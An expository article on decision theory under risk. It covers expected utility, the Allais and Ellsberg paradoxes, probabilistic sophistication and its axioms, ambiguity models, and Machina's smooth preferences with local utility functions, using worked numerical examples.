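# Machina's preferences, betweenness, rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory: models of risk that depend only on probabilities

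## Lotteries, expected utility and the Allais choices

Choice under risk means choosing between options whose outcomes depend on chance, such as insurance policies, shares or bets on a coin, when the chooser knows the probabilities or can at least assign them. The standard account is expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived from axioms in 1947. It holds that a person gives every outcome a utility, multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability and takes the option with the largest sum. Economists and psychologists have since built rival theories. Many of these still assume that a person who has settled on probabilities cares only about which outcomes an option may give and how likely each one is, and always prefers a better chance of a better outcome. Economists call such a person probabilistically sophisticated. These theories change the rule for combining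 utilities with probabilities.

### The vocabulary of risk

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, usually sums of money. A coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails has a mean of $50. If someone finds the flip exactly as good as $40 in hand, their certainty equivalent is $40 and their risk premium, the mean minus the certainty equivalent, is $10. Neither definition depends on a theory of how the person arrived at $40. Cohen (1995), in *Risk-Aversion Concepts in Expected- and Non-Expected-Utility Models*, argues for such model-free definitions because the theories differ on where a dislike of risk comes from.

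One lottery first-order stochastically dominates another if, for every sum, it gives at least as high a chance of getting that sum or more, and for some sum a higher chance. The dominating lottery is better on almost any view. A 60% chance of $100 dominates the coin flip, and so does a flip that pays $100 on heads and $5 on tails. A 40% chance of $200 does not, because it gives a better chance of $200 but a worse chance of at least $100.

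Comparing riskiness is harder. A mean-preserving spread moves probability towards the extremes without changing the mean. For example, if a lottery pays $0, $50 or $100 with chances of 25%, 50% and 25%, moving the probability of $50 equally to $0 and $100 produces the coin flip. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, proved that three definitions of "riskier" are equivalent for lotteries with the same mean: a series of such spreads turns the first lottery into the second; the second has the same distribution as the first plus noise that averages zero whatever the first pays; and nobody with a concave utility function (one in which each extra dollar adds less than the dollar before) prefers the second.

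When two lotteries have the same mean, a person with a concave utility function can still prefer the one with higher variance. For example, a coin flip that pays $20 or nothing has a mean of $10 and a variance of 100. A lottery that pays $5 with probability 90% and $55 with probability 10% has the same mean and a variance of 225. But the second lottery never pays less than $5, so a person who badly needs $5 and has little use for more will prefer it.

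Risk aversion can be weak or strong. A weakly risk-averse person never prefers a lottery to getting its mean for sure, so they never prefer the $100 flip to a sure $50. A strongly risk-averse person dislikes every mean-preserving spread. Strong risk aversion implies weak, because every lottery is a mean-preserving spread of its own mean. Cohen repeats an example by Landsberger and Meilijson to show why the converse is not obvious. The first lottery gives a 49.8% chance each of winning and losing $1,000, a 0.1% chance each of winning and losing $2 million, and otherwise nothing. The second gives a 0.2% chance each of winning and losing $2 million, and otherwise nothing. The second is a mean-preserving spread of the first, so a strongly risk-averse person would not choose it. Yet it has a 99.6% chance of no gain or loss, and Cohen thinks that many weakly risk-averse people would choose it.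 Without a qualifier, "risk aversion" means strong risk aversion.

### Expected utility and the independence axiom

For a lottery that gives outcome x_i with probability p_i, expected utility is

V = p_1 u(x_1) + p_2 u(x_2) + … + p_n u(x_n).

If u(x) is the square root of x, the $100 flip has an expected utility of half of 10, or 5, which is the utility of $25. The certainty equivalent is therefore $25, and so is the risk premium. Under expected utility, weak and strong risk aversion are equivalent. Weak risk aversion over two-outcome lotteries requires the utility of the mean to be at least the mean of the utilities, so u must be concave. If u is concave, no mean-preserving spread can raise expected utility. A weakly risk-averse person who takes the second of Landsberger and Meilijson's lotteries therefore cannot be maximising expected utility.

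Three conditions on preferences are enough to yield the formula, in the version that *The Allais Paradox* (Mongin, 2018) takes from Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage. Preferences must rank all lotteries without cycles, they must be continuous, and they must satisfy the independence axiom, which says that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which is preferred. In symbols, L is at least as good as M if and only if αL + (1−α)N is at least as good as αM + (1−α)N, for every lottery N and every α strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who prefers $40 to the $100 flip must therefore also prefer a 10% chance of $40 to a 5% chance of $100, since both are the original options mixed with a 90% chance of nothing. The intuitive case for the axiom is that with probability 1−α the person gets N whatever they chose, so that branch seems to give no reason to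 prefer either option, and in the other branch they face the original choice between L and M. The argument also assumes that a lottery over lotteries is no different from the single lottery with the same final probabilities.

Independence leads to a weighted sum by the following argument. Let b be the best outcome and w the worst. By continuity, for each outcome x there is some chance u(x) of getting b, with w otherwise, that the person finds exactly as good as x. By independence, replacing x in any lottery with this equivalent gamble leaves the person indifferent, because the rest of the lottery is unchanged. After every outcome is replaced, only b and w remain, and the total chance of b is the sum of the p_i u(x_i). The person prefers a higher chance of b, so this sum ranks all lotteries. Value is then linear in the probabilities, so moving one percentage point of probability from $0 to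 $1 million adds the same amount whatever else the lottery contains.

A diagram makes the restriction visible. Fix three outcomes, worst, middle and best, and plot each lottery by its chance of the worst (p_1, on the horizontal axis) and its chance of the best (p_3, on the vertical). The middle outcome takes up the remaining probability. All the lotteries together fill a triangle, with better ones towards the upper left. Setting expected utility constant and solving for p_3 gives indifference curves with slope

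(u_2 − u_1) / (u_3 − u_2).

This expression contains no probabilities, so the curves are parallel straight lines. The axiom implies the same thing without algebra. If L and M are equally good, mixing each with M shows that every lottery on the segment between them is equally good, so the curve is straight. Mixing both with a third lottery N leaves them equally good and shrinks the segment towards N without changing its direction, so the curves are parallel.

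The steepness of the indifference curves measures risk aversion. Lotteries with equal means also lie on parallel lines, and moving up and to the right along one of them is a mean-preserving spread. If the indifference curves are steeper than the equal-mean lines, every such move makes the person worse off. Machina (1985) points out in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations* that the slope behaves like a discrete version of the usual measure of a utility function's curvature, and that the person with steeper indifference curves is the more risk averse of two people over those three outcomes.

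### Allais's counterexample

The French economist Maurice Allais devised his objection to expected utility in 1952 and published it in 1953. He used sums of 100 and 500 million francs, which later writers usually replace with $1 million and $5 million. A person chooses first between A1 and A2, then between A3 and A4.

| Option | Chance of $0 | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million | Expected utility |
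|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| A2 | 1% | 89% | 10% | 1.005 |
| A3 | 90% | 0 | 10% | 0.115 |
| A4 | 89% | 11% | 0 | 0.110 |

The last column uses utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 1.15 for $5 million, and we will use the same numbers to compare the other models. The first two set the origin and unit of the scale. The third implies that a person is indifferent between $1 million for sure and about an 87% chance of $5 million. An expected utility maximiser with these utilities is quite risk averse but still picks A2 and A3. If the utility of $5 million falls below 1.1, both choices switch, to A1 and A4.

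Many people choose A1 and A3, and no utilities whatever can produce that pair. Preferring A1 to A2 means

u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.89 u($1m) + 0.01 u($0),

or, after subtracting 0.89 u($1m) from both sides,

0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0).

Preferring A3 to A4 means

0.10 u($5m) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m) + 0.89 u($0),

and subtracting 0.89 u($0) gives the previous inequality with its direction reversed. In the triangle, going from A1 to A2 adds one point of probability to nothing and ten points to $5 million, and going from A4 to A3 does exactly the same. Both steps have slope 10. With parallel indifference lines they are either both improvements or both losses.

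So far, the contradiction is evidence only against expected utility as a whole. To trace it to independence, Mongin introduces a lottery that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. A1 then offers an 11% chance of $1 million, and A2 an 11% chance of this lottery. In both, the remaining 89% chance is of $1 million. A4 and A3 are the same as A1 and A2 respectively, except that the remaining 89% chance is of nothing. By independence, this difference should not affect which option people prefer in each pair. The rewriting assumes that lotteries over lotteries can be treated as single lotteries, so someone defending independence could blame that assumption instead. Allais thought that at least some of the people who chose this way understood the probability calculus.

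Mongin shows that Allais had "the rational man" in mind, not common mistakes, and held that very prudent people could sensibly choose A1 and A3. Decision theorists generally treated the example as evidence about actual behavior only from the late 1970s, and in 2021 economists were still testing how robust the pattern is, according to Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022).

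### The two effects

Allais's example is one case of the common consequence effect. A person chooses between a sure sum and a riskier lottery, each received with probability p, and otherwise gets the same consequence under both options. People tend to take the safer option when the common consequence is good and the riskier one when it is bad. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, produced the effect without stating any probabilities, by tying payoffs to the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. They asked 156 money managers to choose between $25,000 for certain and an option that paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. The certain sum was chosen by 68%. When both options instead paid nothing in the first of these cases, 77% chose the one that could pay $75,000. Just over half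 of the managers made both choices, which violates independence.

The common ratio effect also goes back to Allais. A person chooses between a chance p of a smaller prize and a chance q of a larger one, with p greater than q, and then chooses again after both chances are reduced by the same factor. Under expected utility, with the utility of nothing set at zero, the reduction multiplies both expected utilities by the same number, so the preference cannot change. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that Machina cites, 86% of subjects preferred a 90% chance of $3,000 to a 45% chance of $6,000. When the chances were 0.2% and 0.1%, which have the same ratio, 73% preferred the chance of $6,000.

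Both effects fit indifference curves that get steeper towards better lotteries, a pattern known as fanning out.

### Why the first prospect theory favours dominated lotteries

An obvious fix is to assume that people distort probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky's original prospect theory of 1979 does this by replacing each probability p with a weight π(p). For lotteries with up to two prizes and some chance of nothing, it multiplies the value of each prize by the weight on its probability and adds the results. If people overweight small probabilities and underweight those just short of certainty, they can choose both A1 and A3.

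Because π acts on each probability separately, it can assign a higher value to a dominated lottery. Suppose π(0.05) is 0.10 and π(0.10) is 0.15, and let value equal money. A 10% chance of $100 is then worth 15. Split it into a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $99, and the new lottery is worth 10 + 9.9, or 19.9, although the original dominates it. *Responses to Puzzles* (Sarver 2024) makes this kind of split in general terms. If two small weights instead add up to less than the weight of the combined chance, a split that slightly improves the prize can lower the lottery's value. To avoid both problems, π(p) + π(q) must equal π(p + q) whenever p and q add up to less than one. An increasing π that meets this condition is proportional to probability everywhere short of certainty, which removes most of the distortion. The problem is worse for lotteries with many outcomes. If π(0.01) is 0.03,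 fifty slightly different prizes of about $100, at 1% each, are together worth about $150, more than any of the prizes.

Kahneman and Tversky added an editing stage, in which people discard an option when another visibly dominates it. This stops people from choosing the split lottery over the original, but it makes their preferences cyclic. With the weights above, the person prefers $17 for sure to the 10% chance of $100 (17 against 15), and prefers the split lottery to $17 (19.9 against 17). But when offered the split lottery and the original together, they discard the split one and take the original. A trader could move them repeatedly through these three choices, charging a small fee for each swap. Machina considers a built-in preference for dominated lotteries enough to disqualify a model even as a description of behaviour. Tversky and Kahneman take a milder view. They note that many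 theorists are reluctant to give up dominance, and concede that the later version of their theory, which respects it, cannot explain why people sometimes choose dominated lotteries when the dominance is hard to see. Still, to replace expected utility across economics, a model has to handle lotteries with any number of outcomes, and the value it gives a prize cannot jump when the prize is split into two nearly equal ones.

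Four families of models meet that demand and still allow A1 and A3. Machina's smooth preferences let value be any differentiable function of the probabilities. For small changes around any one lottery, a person then behaves like an expected utility maximiser, with a utility function that may differ from lottery to lottery. Betweenness preferences keep the indifference curves straight but not parallel. They include Faruk Gul's disappointment aversion, in which outcomes below the lottery's own value get extra weight. Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed for choice under risk in 1982, distorts the chance of getting a given outcome or better instead of the chance of each outcome. Cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 successor to the 1979 theory, applies that kind of weighting separately to gains and losses, measured from a reference point, and gives losses more weight than gains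 of the same size.

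## What probabilistic sophistication means and what it rules out

The money managers who bet on the Dow Jones index had no stated probabilities. They chose among acts, which specify an outcome for each state of the world without assigning probabilities to the states. The statistician Leonard Savage built his 1954 theory of choice on acts. A state describes everything that affects the outcome, which in this case is the next day's change in the index. An event is a set of states, such as a rise of 30 to 35 points.

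A probabilistically sophisticated person evaluates an act in two steps. They first assign a probability to every event, which turns the act into a lottery. Suppose a manager gives a 10% chance to a rise of 30 to 35 points and a 20% chance to a larger rise. The option that paid $25,000, nothing or $75,000 then becomes a lottery with chances of 70%, 10% and 20%. The person then compares this lottery with others, using some function V. If p is the probability and f the act,

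U(f) = V(the lottery that f induces under p).

V can take any form, including expected utility, that gives a dominating lottery a higher value. An act's value depends only on the lottery it induces, so a bet on the weather is exactly as good as any other act that induces the same lottery.

### Inferring beliefs from bets

In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed inferring a person's probabilities from what a bet is worth to them. Let the utility of $100 be 1 and that of nothing be 0. If a person values a sure sum m as much as a bet that pays $100 if event E happens and nothing otherwise, expected utility implies that p(E) = u(m). But the method fails for people who do not maximise expected utility. Suppose someone thinks a coin is fair but gives a 50% chance of a prize a weight of only 0.4. Ramsey's formula then yields 0.4 for both heads and tails, instead of 0.5. Neth (2023) argues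 in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* that it would be odd to conclude that such people have no probabilities, since someone with Allais's preferences presumably used probabilities to arrive at them.

Comparing two bets with the same prize avoids the problem. Someone who would rather win $100 on heads than on tails considers heads more likely, as long as they give higher probabilities higher weights. Savage defined "more likely" this way, but his axioms also imply expected utility. In *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, Machina and Schmeidler (1992) derived probabilities from preferences using axioms that do not imply expected utility.

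### Probabilities without expected utility

Kopylov (2003), in *Subjective Probabilities on "Small" Domains*, sets out Savage's six axioms and the changes that the 1992 theorem makes to them.

| Savage's axiom | What it requires | In the 1992 theorem |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Preferences rank all acts, without cycles | Kept |
| P2, the sure-thing principle | If two acts agree outside an event, what they give there does not affect the preference between them | Dropped |
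| P3 | A better outcome on any event improves an act, unless the person treats the event as impossible | Kept |
| P4 | Which of two events a person would rather bet on does not depend on the stakes | Strengthened |
| P5 | Some outcome is better than some other | Kept |
| P6 | If f is better than g, the states divide into finitely many events so unlikely that putting a given outcome on any one of them, in either act, does not reverse the preference | Kept |

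The sure-thing principle is the version of independence that applies to acts instead of lotteries, and Allais's choices violate it. Grant and Kajii (2005), in *Probabilistically Sophisticated Multiple Priors*, write his options as acts, which we can picture as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. A1 and A4 pay $1 million on tickets 90 to 100, while A2 and A3 pay $5 million on tickets 90 to 99 and nothing on ticket 100. Tickets 1 to 89 pay $1 million under both A1 and A2, and nothing under both A3 and A4. By the sure-thing principle, those 89 tickets should not affect either choice, so a person who prefers A1 to A2 must prefer A4 to A3.

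The strengthened version of P4, usually written P4*, concerns swaps. Take two events E and F that cannot both happen, an outcome x better than y, and an outcome x′ better than y′. Let h and h′ stand for anything the acts might give when neither E nor F happens, and read ≽ as "is at least as good as". P4* says that if

(x on E, y on F, h elsewhere) ≽ (y on E, x on F, h elsewhere),

then

(x′ on E, y′ on F, h′ elsewhere) ≽ (y′ on E, x′ on F, h′ elsewhere).

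Suppose a bet on a football match pays $100 if the home team wins, nothing if the away team wins and $20 for a draw, and someone prefers it to the same bet with the first two prizes swapped. They must then also want the larger prize on the home team when the prizes for a win are $10 and $5 and a draw pays $1,000. Only their belief that a home win is at least as likely as an away win stays the same across these bets.

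Savage's axioms imply P4*. The sure-thing principle lets us replace h with y, which turns both acts into simple bets on E or F. P4 then lets us change the stakes, and a second use of the sure-thing principle lets us substitute h′. P4* implies P4, but with three or more outcomes it does not imply the sure-thing principle. Allais's choices violate the sure-thing principle but are consistent with P4*. A1 pays $1 million on every ticket, so swapping its outcomes cannot produce A2, and P4* does not link the preference between A1 and A2 to the one between A4 and A3.

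By the theorem, preferences satisfy P1, P3, P4*, P5 and P6 if and only if the formula U(f) = V(lottery) represents them, where V respects stochastic dominance and changes continuously as one lottery is gradually mixed into another. The probability p is unique, and every event contains events of every lower probability.

The proof first constructs p, using essentially Savage's method. The axioms guarantee that, for any n, the states can be divided into n equally likely events. If k is the largest number of these events that are together no more likely than E, then k/n approaches p(E) as n grows. The proof then shows that preferences over acts reduce to preferences over lotteries. If two acts induce the same lottery under p, one can be turned into the other by a series of swaps of outcomes between equally likely events. By P4*, each swap leaves the person indifferent, so the two acts are equally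 good.

Probabilistic sophistication separates beliefs from attitudes to risk. A person's choice of which event should carry the better prize reveals their probabilities p, and their ranking of lotteries reveals the function V. Two people with the same p and different functions V will agree on which of two events to bet on, although one may pay $45 for the bet and the other $30.

P6 requires infinitely many states. With finitely many states, a person's likelihood ranking can be complete, free of cycles and unaffected by adding the same event to both sides of a comparison, and still not match any probability. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found an example with five states in 1959. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) shows that a ranking of this kind matches a probability exactly when a certain extension of it contains no cycles.

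Another way to avoid the problem is to use objective lotteries, whose chances are known. In *Bayes Without Bernoulli* (Machina and Schmeidler, 1994; journal version 1995), an act can pay such a lottery in each state. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, state the central axiom, replacement. Suppose $100 is the best outcome and nothing is the worst. A person finds $100 on a home win exactly as good as a 60% chance of $100 if either team wins, where both bets otherwise pay nothing. Then for any lotteries L and M, getting L on a home win and M on an away win must be exactly as good as getting the mixture 0.6L + 0.4M if either team wins, whatever a draw pays. The 60% is the person's probability of a home win, given that the match is not drawn. The resulting formula mixes the states' lotteries, weighting each by its state's probability under p, and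 applies V to the mixture. It works with finitely many states.

### Does dominance belong in the definition?

The 1992 theorem includes stochastic dominance in probabilistic sophistication. Epstein and Zhang (2000), in *Subjective Probabilities on Subjectively Unambiguous Events*, adopt the same definition, but remark that dominance is unrelated to whether a person relies on probabilities. Grant (1995), in *Subjective Probability without Monotonicity*, considers a mother with one indivisible good and two children. She is indifferent between the children, but would rather flip a coin than give the good to either of them outright. If p is the first child's chance of getting the good, p(1−p) represents her preferences. It is highest when p is one half and zero when either child is certain to get the good. Her preferences depend only on probabilities, but she prefers a mixture of two equally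 good outcomes to either one, which violates dominance.

Grant replaces P3 with either of two weaker conditions. Both apply when someone prefers x to y on a combined event E∪F, with the rest of the act fixed. The first requires that they also prefer x on E and y on F to y on both. The second requires that they prefer x on both to x on E and y on F. The mother satisfies the first, because she always prefers an intermediate chance to the worse of the two chances on either side of it. She can violate the second, because she may prefer the intermediate chance to the better one too.

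Chew and Sagi (2005), in *Event Exchangeability*, the working version of a 2006 paper, need neither dominance nor continuity. They call two disjoint events exchangeable if swapping the outcomes on them never matters to the person, whatever the outcomes are and whatever happens elsewhere. They then impose three axioms:

- A sequence of disjoint events, each exchangeable with the next, must be finite, unless the person treats the events as impossible.
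- Of any two disjoint events, one contains a part that is exchangeable with the other.
- If E and F are exchangeable, adding a further possible event to E makes it too large to be exchangeable with F or any part of F.

These axioms hold if and only if there is a unique probability measure that assigns exchangeable events equal probabilities, is rich enough to match events in size, and leaves the person indifferent between acts with the same lottery. They allow a person who ranks lotteries by their mean and, when the means are equal, prefers the lower variance. The 1992 theorem excludes that person, because an arbitrarily small change in the mean can reverse a preference based on variance. But Chew and Sagi's axioms exclude the mother when one child or the other must get the good. She is indifferent between a 40% and a 60% chance for the first child, so an event with probability 0.4 is exchangeable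 with its complement and also with part of that complement. Chew and Sagi reply that adding an outcome in which neither child gets anything would probably remove the problem.

Neth weakens the axioms in another way, so that people can have probabilities without being probabilistically sophisticated. He cites an experiment by Birnbaum and Navarrete in which most subjects preferred a lottery with a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96 to one with a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96, although the second dominates the first. Neth's axioms restrict only bets with two outcomes, such as $100 on an event and nothing otherwise. They give a unique probability that matches the person's comparisons of likelihood, but leave open how the person ranks more complicated acts and allow some acts to be incomparable.

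For gambles over money, requiring dominance excludes few preferences of interest, and "probabilistically sophisticated" includes it from here on.

### The Ellsberg urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red and the other 60 are black or yellow, in unknown proportions. A person chooses between bets 1 and 2, then between bets 3 and 4, on the color of one ball drawn from the urn.

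| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People typically choose bets 1 and 4. Bet 1 wins with a known chance of 1/3, while the chance of winning bet 2 could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Bet 4 wins with a known chance of 2/3, while the chance of winning bet 3 is between 1/3 and 1.

Suppose the person had a probability for each colour. Each bet would then be a lottery over $100 and nothing, and by dominance the one with the higher chance of $100 is better. Preferring bet 1 to bet 2 means

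p(red) > p(black).

Preferring bet 4 to bet 3 means

p(black) + p(yellow) > p(red) + p(yellow),

so p(black) > p(red). No probability satisfies both inequalities. The argument never uses the form of V, so moving from expected utility to any other probabilistically sophisticated model does not help.

The argument that probabilistic sophistication rules out the usual choices does use dominance. Suppose someone thinks that 30% of the balls are black and values a chance p of $100 at p(1−p), as the mother would. They value bets 1 and 4 at 0.222 and bets 2 and 3 at 0.21, which fits the usual choices. But they also find $100 for sure no better than nothing, which violates dominance.

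Allais's choices and Ellsberg's both violate the sure-thing principle, but only Ellsberg's violate P4*. Bets 1 and 2 differ only in which of red and black pays $100 and which pays nothing, and so do bets 3 and 4. The second pair differs from the first only in the prize on yellow, which should not affect the choice under P4*. People in Allais's example agree on all the probabilities but do not combine them by the linear formula, whereas people in Ellsberg's do not treat the events as having probabilities at all. Economists call the uncertainty in Ellsberg's example ambiguity, as opposed to risk.

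Ellsberg tried his example on colleagues. In a passage that Kopylov quotes, he reports that Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu kept to Savage's axioms, or said they would, and that some others violated them cheerfully. Others, including Savage himself, violated them "sadly but persistently".

### When ambiguity models are probabilistically sophisticated

A common response to Ellsberg is maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. The person has a set of probability distributions, called priors, and values each act by its lowest expected utility over the set. Suppose every prior for the urn gives red a probability of 1/3, and the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3 across the priors. With utilities of 1 for $100 and 0 for nothing, the four bets are worth 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so the person chooses bets 1 and 4.

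Grant and Kajii report that Massimo Marinacci proved in 2002 that a maxmin model can be probabilistically sophisticated only with a single prior, if all the priors in the set agree on the probability of at least one event and that probability is strictly between 0 and 1. Red is such an event. Under this model, a person whose choices depend only on probabilities over a rich collection of events that includes an event like red must maximise expected utility on that collection. They can still choose bets 1 and 4 from the urn, but not Allais's A1 and A3 from known chances.

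Strzalecki's proof in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Variational Preferences* (2011) shows why. Let q be the single probability on which the person's choices depend. The set of priors must treat events with equal q alike, so if all priors agree on the probability of one event, they must agree on the probability of every event with the same q. Two smaller disjoint events with equal q can each be combined with the same third event to reach the q of that first event, so each prior must give the two smaller events equal probability. When the state space is divided into n events that are equally likely under q, each prior therefore gives every one of them probability 1/n. As n grows, this forces every prior to equal q.

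Without an event on which the priors agree, the two kinds of model overlap more. Grant and Kajii show that rank-dependent utility with a convex weighting function w is also a maxmin model, whose set contains every prior that gives each event E a probability of at least w(p(E)). In a simple case, the set contains every mixture of 99% p and 1% any distribution, so an act's value is 99% of its expected utility plus 1% of its worst utility. With the utilities we used for Allais's options, A1 is worth 1 and A2 0.995, while A3 is worth 0.114 and A4 0.109, so the person chooses A1 and A3. The priors disagree about every event that is neither certain nor impossible. An event with p = 30%, for example, gets anything from 29.7% to 30.7%. This case fails the continuity condition of the 1992 theorem, because value jumps when a worse outcome first becomes possible, but smoother convex functions can produce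 the same choices. Gul's disappointment aversion, when it overweights disappointing outcomes, also amounts to a worst case over distorted probabilities.

Strzalecki extends Marinacci's result to variational preferences, which rank acts by the minimum, over all probabilities r, of expected utility under r plus a penalty c(r). Implausible probabilities have a high penalty, so they determine the minimum less often. Maxmin is the case where the penalty is zero for the priors and infinite for all other probabilities. Under technical conditions, a probabilistically sophisticated variational preference must be expected utility if the independence axiom holds for bets on even one event that is neither certain nor impossible. Strzalecki shows that, for maxmin preferences, this independence condition is equivalent to Marinacci's condition.

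The result does not apply to the multiplier preferences of Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, because independence fails for bets on every such event. Their cost measures how far r lies from a reference probability q, and the minimum is −θ log E_q[exp(−u/θ)], where E_q is the expected value under q and θ sets the weight on this distance. The minimum depends only on the distribution of utility under q, so the preferences are probabilistically sophisticated. They differ from expected utility only because acts in Strzalecki's setting can pay objective lotteries. They rank acts that pay plain outcomes exactly as expected utility does with the utility function −exp(−u/θ).

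### Probabilities for some events only

A person who makes Ellsberg's choices may still use probabilities for events like drawing red. Epstein and Zhang use the reversal in the urn to define which events are ambiguous. An event is unambiguous if changing the outcome on it never changes which of two other events a person would rather bet on, and if the same holds for its complement. Yellow fails this test because changing the outcome on it causes the reversal. They show that, under some further axioms, choices among acts that depend only on unambiguous events are probabilistically sophisticated.

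The overlap of two such events may itself be ambiguous. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls in four colours, and a person knows only that there are 50 red and black balls in total, and 50 green and black balls in total. The events "red or black" and "green or black" have known probabilities, but their overlap, black, does not. Kopylov therefore extends the 1992 theorem to collections of events that can leave out such overlaps. The extended theorem does not describe how people choose among ambiguous acts.

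*Disappointment concordance and duet expectiles* (2024) generalises probabilistic sophistication to n-probabilistic sophistication, which keeps all the events but lets n probabilities jointly determine choice. For example, an investor may use one probability to judge how an asset will perform, while market prices imply another. Two assets with the same distribution under both probabilities have the same expected utility and the same price, so the investor is indifferent between them.

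Two models of ambiguity from 2025 allow non-expected-utility preferences over known risks. Van Oosten and Wang (2025), in *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source*, assume a set of events with given probabilities, and require only that choices among acts depending on those events respect the probabilities. They give every other event a matching probability, which is the known chance of a prize that a person finds exactly as good as getting the same prize if the event happens. If a person finds $100 on black exactly as good as a 25% chance of $100, the matching probability of black is 25%. Unlike ordinary probabilities, the matching probabilities of black and yellow need not add up to 2/3, the probability of "black or yellow". The model then applies a weighting function to the matching probabilities, and it reduces to rank-dependent utility when the chances are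 known.

In *Expected balanced uncertain utility*, Grant, Roorda and Yang (2025) instead let preferences determine which events have probabilities. An event qualifies if, for any two acts f and g, a person prefers f to g whenever they would improve g by switching to f only if the event happens, and would also improve it by switching only if the event does not happen. This condition is weaker than the sure-thing principle and leads to betweenness preferences over the events that qualify. The same person can therefore choose A1 and A3 from Allais's options and bets 1 and 4 from Ellsberg's urn.

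## Machina's smooth preferences

Probabilistic sophistication places few restrictions on V, the function that gives each lottery its value. In *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom* (1982), the economist Mark Machina studied the case where V is smooth, meaning that value has no kinks as the probabilities change. He showed that smoothness is enough to recover the main tools of expected utility, including its tests for risk aversion. He also proposed a condition on V to account for Allais's choices and several other patterns of behaviour.

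### The local utility function

Just as a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, a smooth V is nearly linear in the probabilities for small changes around any one lottery. Since a linear V amounts to expected utility, a person with smooth preferences ranks small changes as an expected utility maximiser would.

Suppose lottery F gives outcome x_i with probability p_i, and a nearby lottery G gives it with probability q_i. Then

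V(G) − V(F) = U(x_1; F)(q_1 − p_1) + … + U(x_n; F)(q_n − p_n) + remainder,

where the remainder becomes negligible, relative to the distance between the lotteries, as G approaches F. The function U(x; F) is the local utility function at F. To compute it, mix a small chance t of x into F, divide the change in V by t, and let t go to zero. Adding a constant to U makes no difference, because the changes in probability sum to zero. Under expected utility, U(x; F) is the ordinary utility function u(x) at every F. In other models it varies with F, as the slope of a curve varies from point to point.

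Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2015), in *Stochastic Dominance Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, give the example of an investor who values a lottery at its mean minus γ/2 times its variance. If m is the mean of F, the local utility function is

U(x; F) = x − (γ/2)(x − m)².

The second term penalises outcomes far from the mean, and the mean depends on everything else the lottery might pay.

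### Three theorems

Most choices are between lotteries that are not close together. To compare F with a distant G, let F_a be the mixture that gives G with probability a and F otherwise, and raise a gradually from 0 to 1. The local utility function at F_a gives the effect of each small increase, and adding up these effects gives

V(G) − V(F) = ∫₀¹ [U(x_1; F_a)(q_1 − p_1) + … + U(x_n; F_a)(q_n − p_n)] da.

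This equation is exact because the remainders vanish as the steps shrink. If the move towards G raises expected utility under every local utility function along the path, the person prefers G to F, however far apart they are. Machina used such paths to extend three results from expected utility to all smooth preferences.

A person respects first-order stochastic dominance, in the sense of never disliking a dominating lottery, if and only if their local utility functions never fall as the sum of money rises (Machina 2000, *Payoff Kinks in Preferences Over Lotteries*). To get from a lottery to one that dominates it, we move probability from lower sums to higher ones. No such move is a loss if the local utility functions never fall, and each is a gain if they are increasing. Conversely, if some local utility function gave $60 a lower value than $50, shifting a little probability from $50 to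 $60 would make the person worse off.

The mean-variance investor fails this test because their local utility falls once x exceeds the mean by more than 1/γ. If γ is 0.01, for example, the investor turns down a free 1% chance of $1,000. The gamble has a mean of 10 and a variance of 9,900, so its value is 10 − 49.5 = −39.5.

A person dislikes mean-preserving spreads if and only if every local utility function is concave. Take two points of probability from $50 and give one each to $40 and $60. For small changes around F, the effect on value is proportional to

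U($40; F) − 2U($50; F) + U($60; F),

which is never positive if U is concave. Larger spreads are accumulations of such steps. If a local utility function is convex over some range of sums, a small spread within that range raises value. In the probability triangle, a risk-averse person's indifference curves can therefore bend, as long as they are steeper than the equal-mean lines everywhere.

The third theorem compares two people, Ann and Bob. Ann is more risk averse than Bob if and only if her local utility function is more concave than his at every lottery. The usual measure of concavity is the Arrow–Pratt ratio −U″/U′, where the primes denote derivatives with respect to x. Suppose we spread out a lottery's payoffs and improve them just enough to leave Bob indifferent. Near any lottery, both behave like expected utility maximisers, and under expected utility the person with the more concave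 function loses from a small change of this kind. We can break a large change into small ones that each leave Bob indifferent, and Ann loses at every step. If we start from a sure sum, the same argument shows that Ann's certainty equivalent for a lottery is never higher than Bob's.

### A quadratic example

After a linear function of the probabilities, the simplest smooth function is a quadratic one. Machina's example uses two functions of the outcome, R and S:

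V(F) = E[R] + (E[S])²/2,

where E is the expected value under F. To find the local utility function, write s for E[S] and mix a small chance t of another lottery G into F. If the expected value of S is higher by d under G than under F, then E[S] rises from s to s + td, and half its square rises by tsd + t²d²/2. The last term becomes negligible as t shrinks. Since E[R] is already linear, the total effect is t times the difference between G and F in the expected value of R + sS. Therefore

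U(x; F) = R(x) + S(x)E[S].

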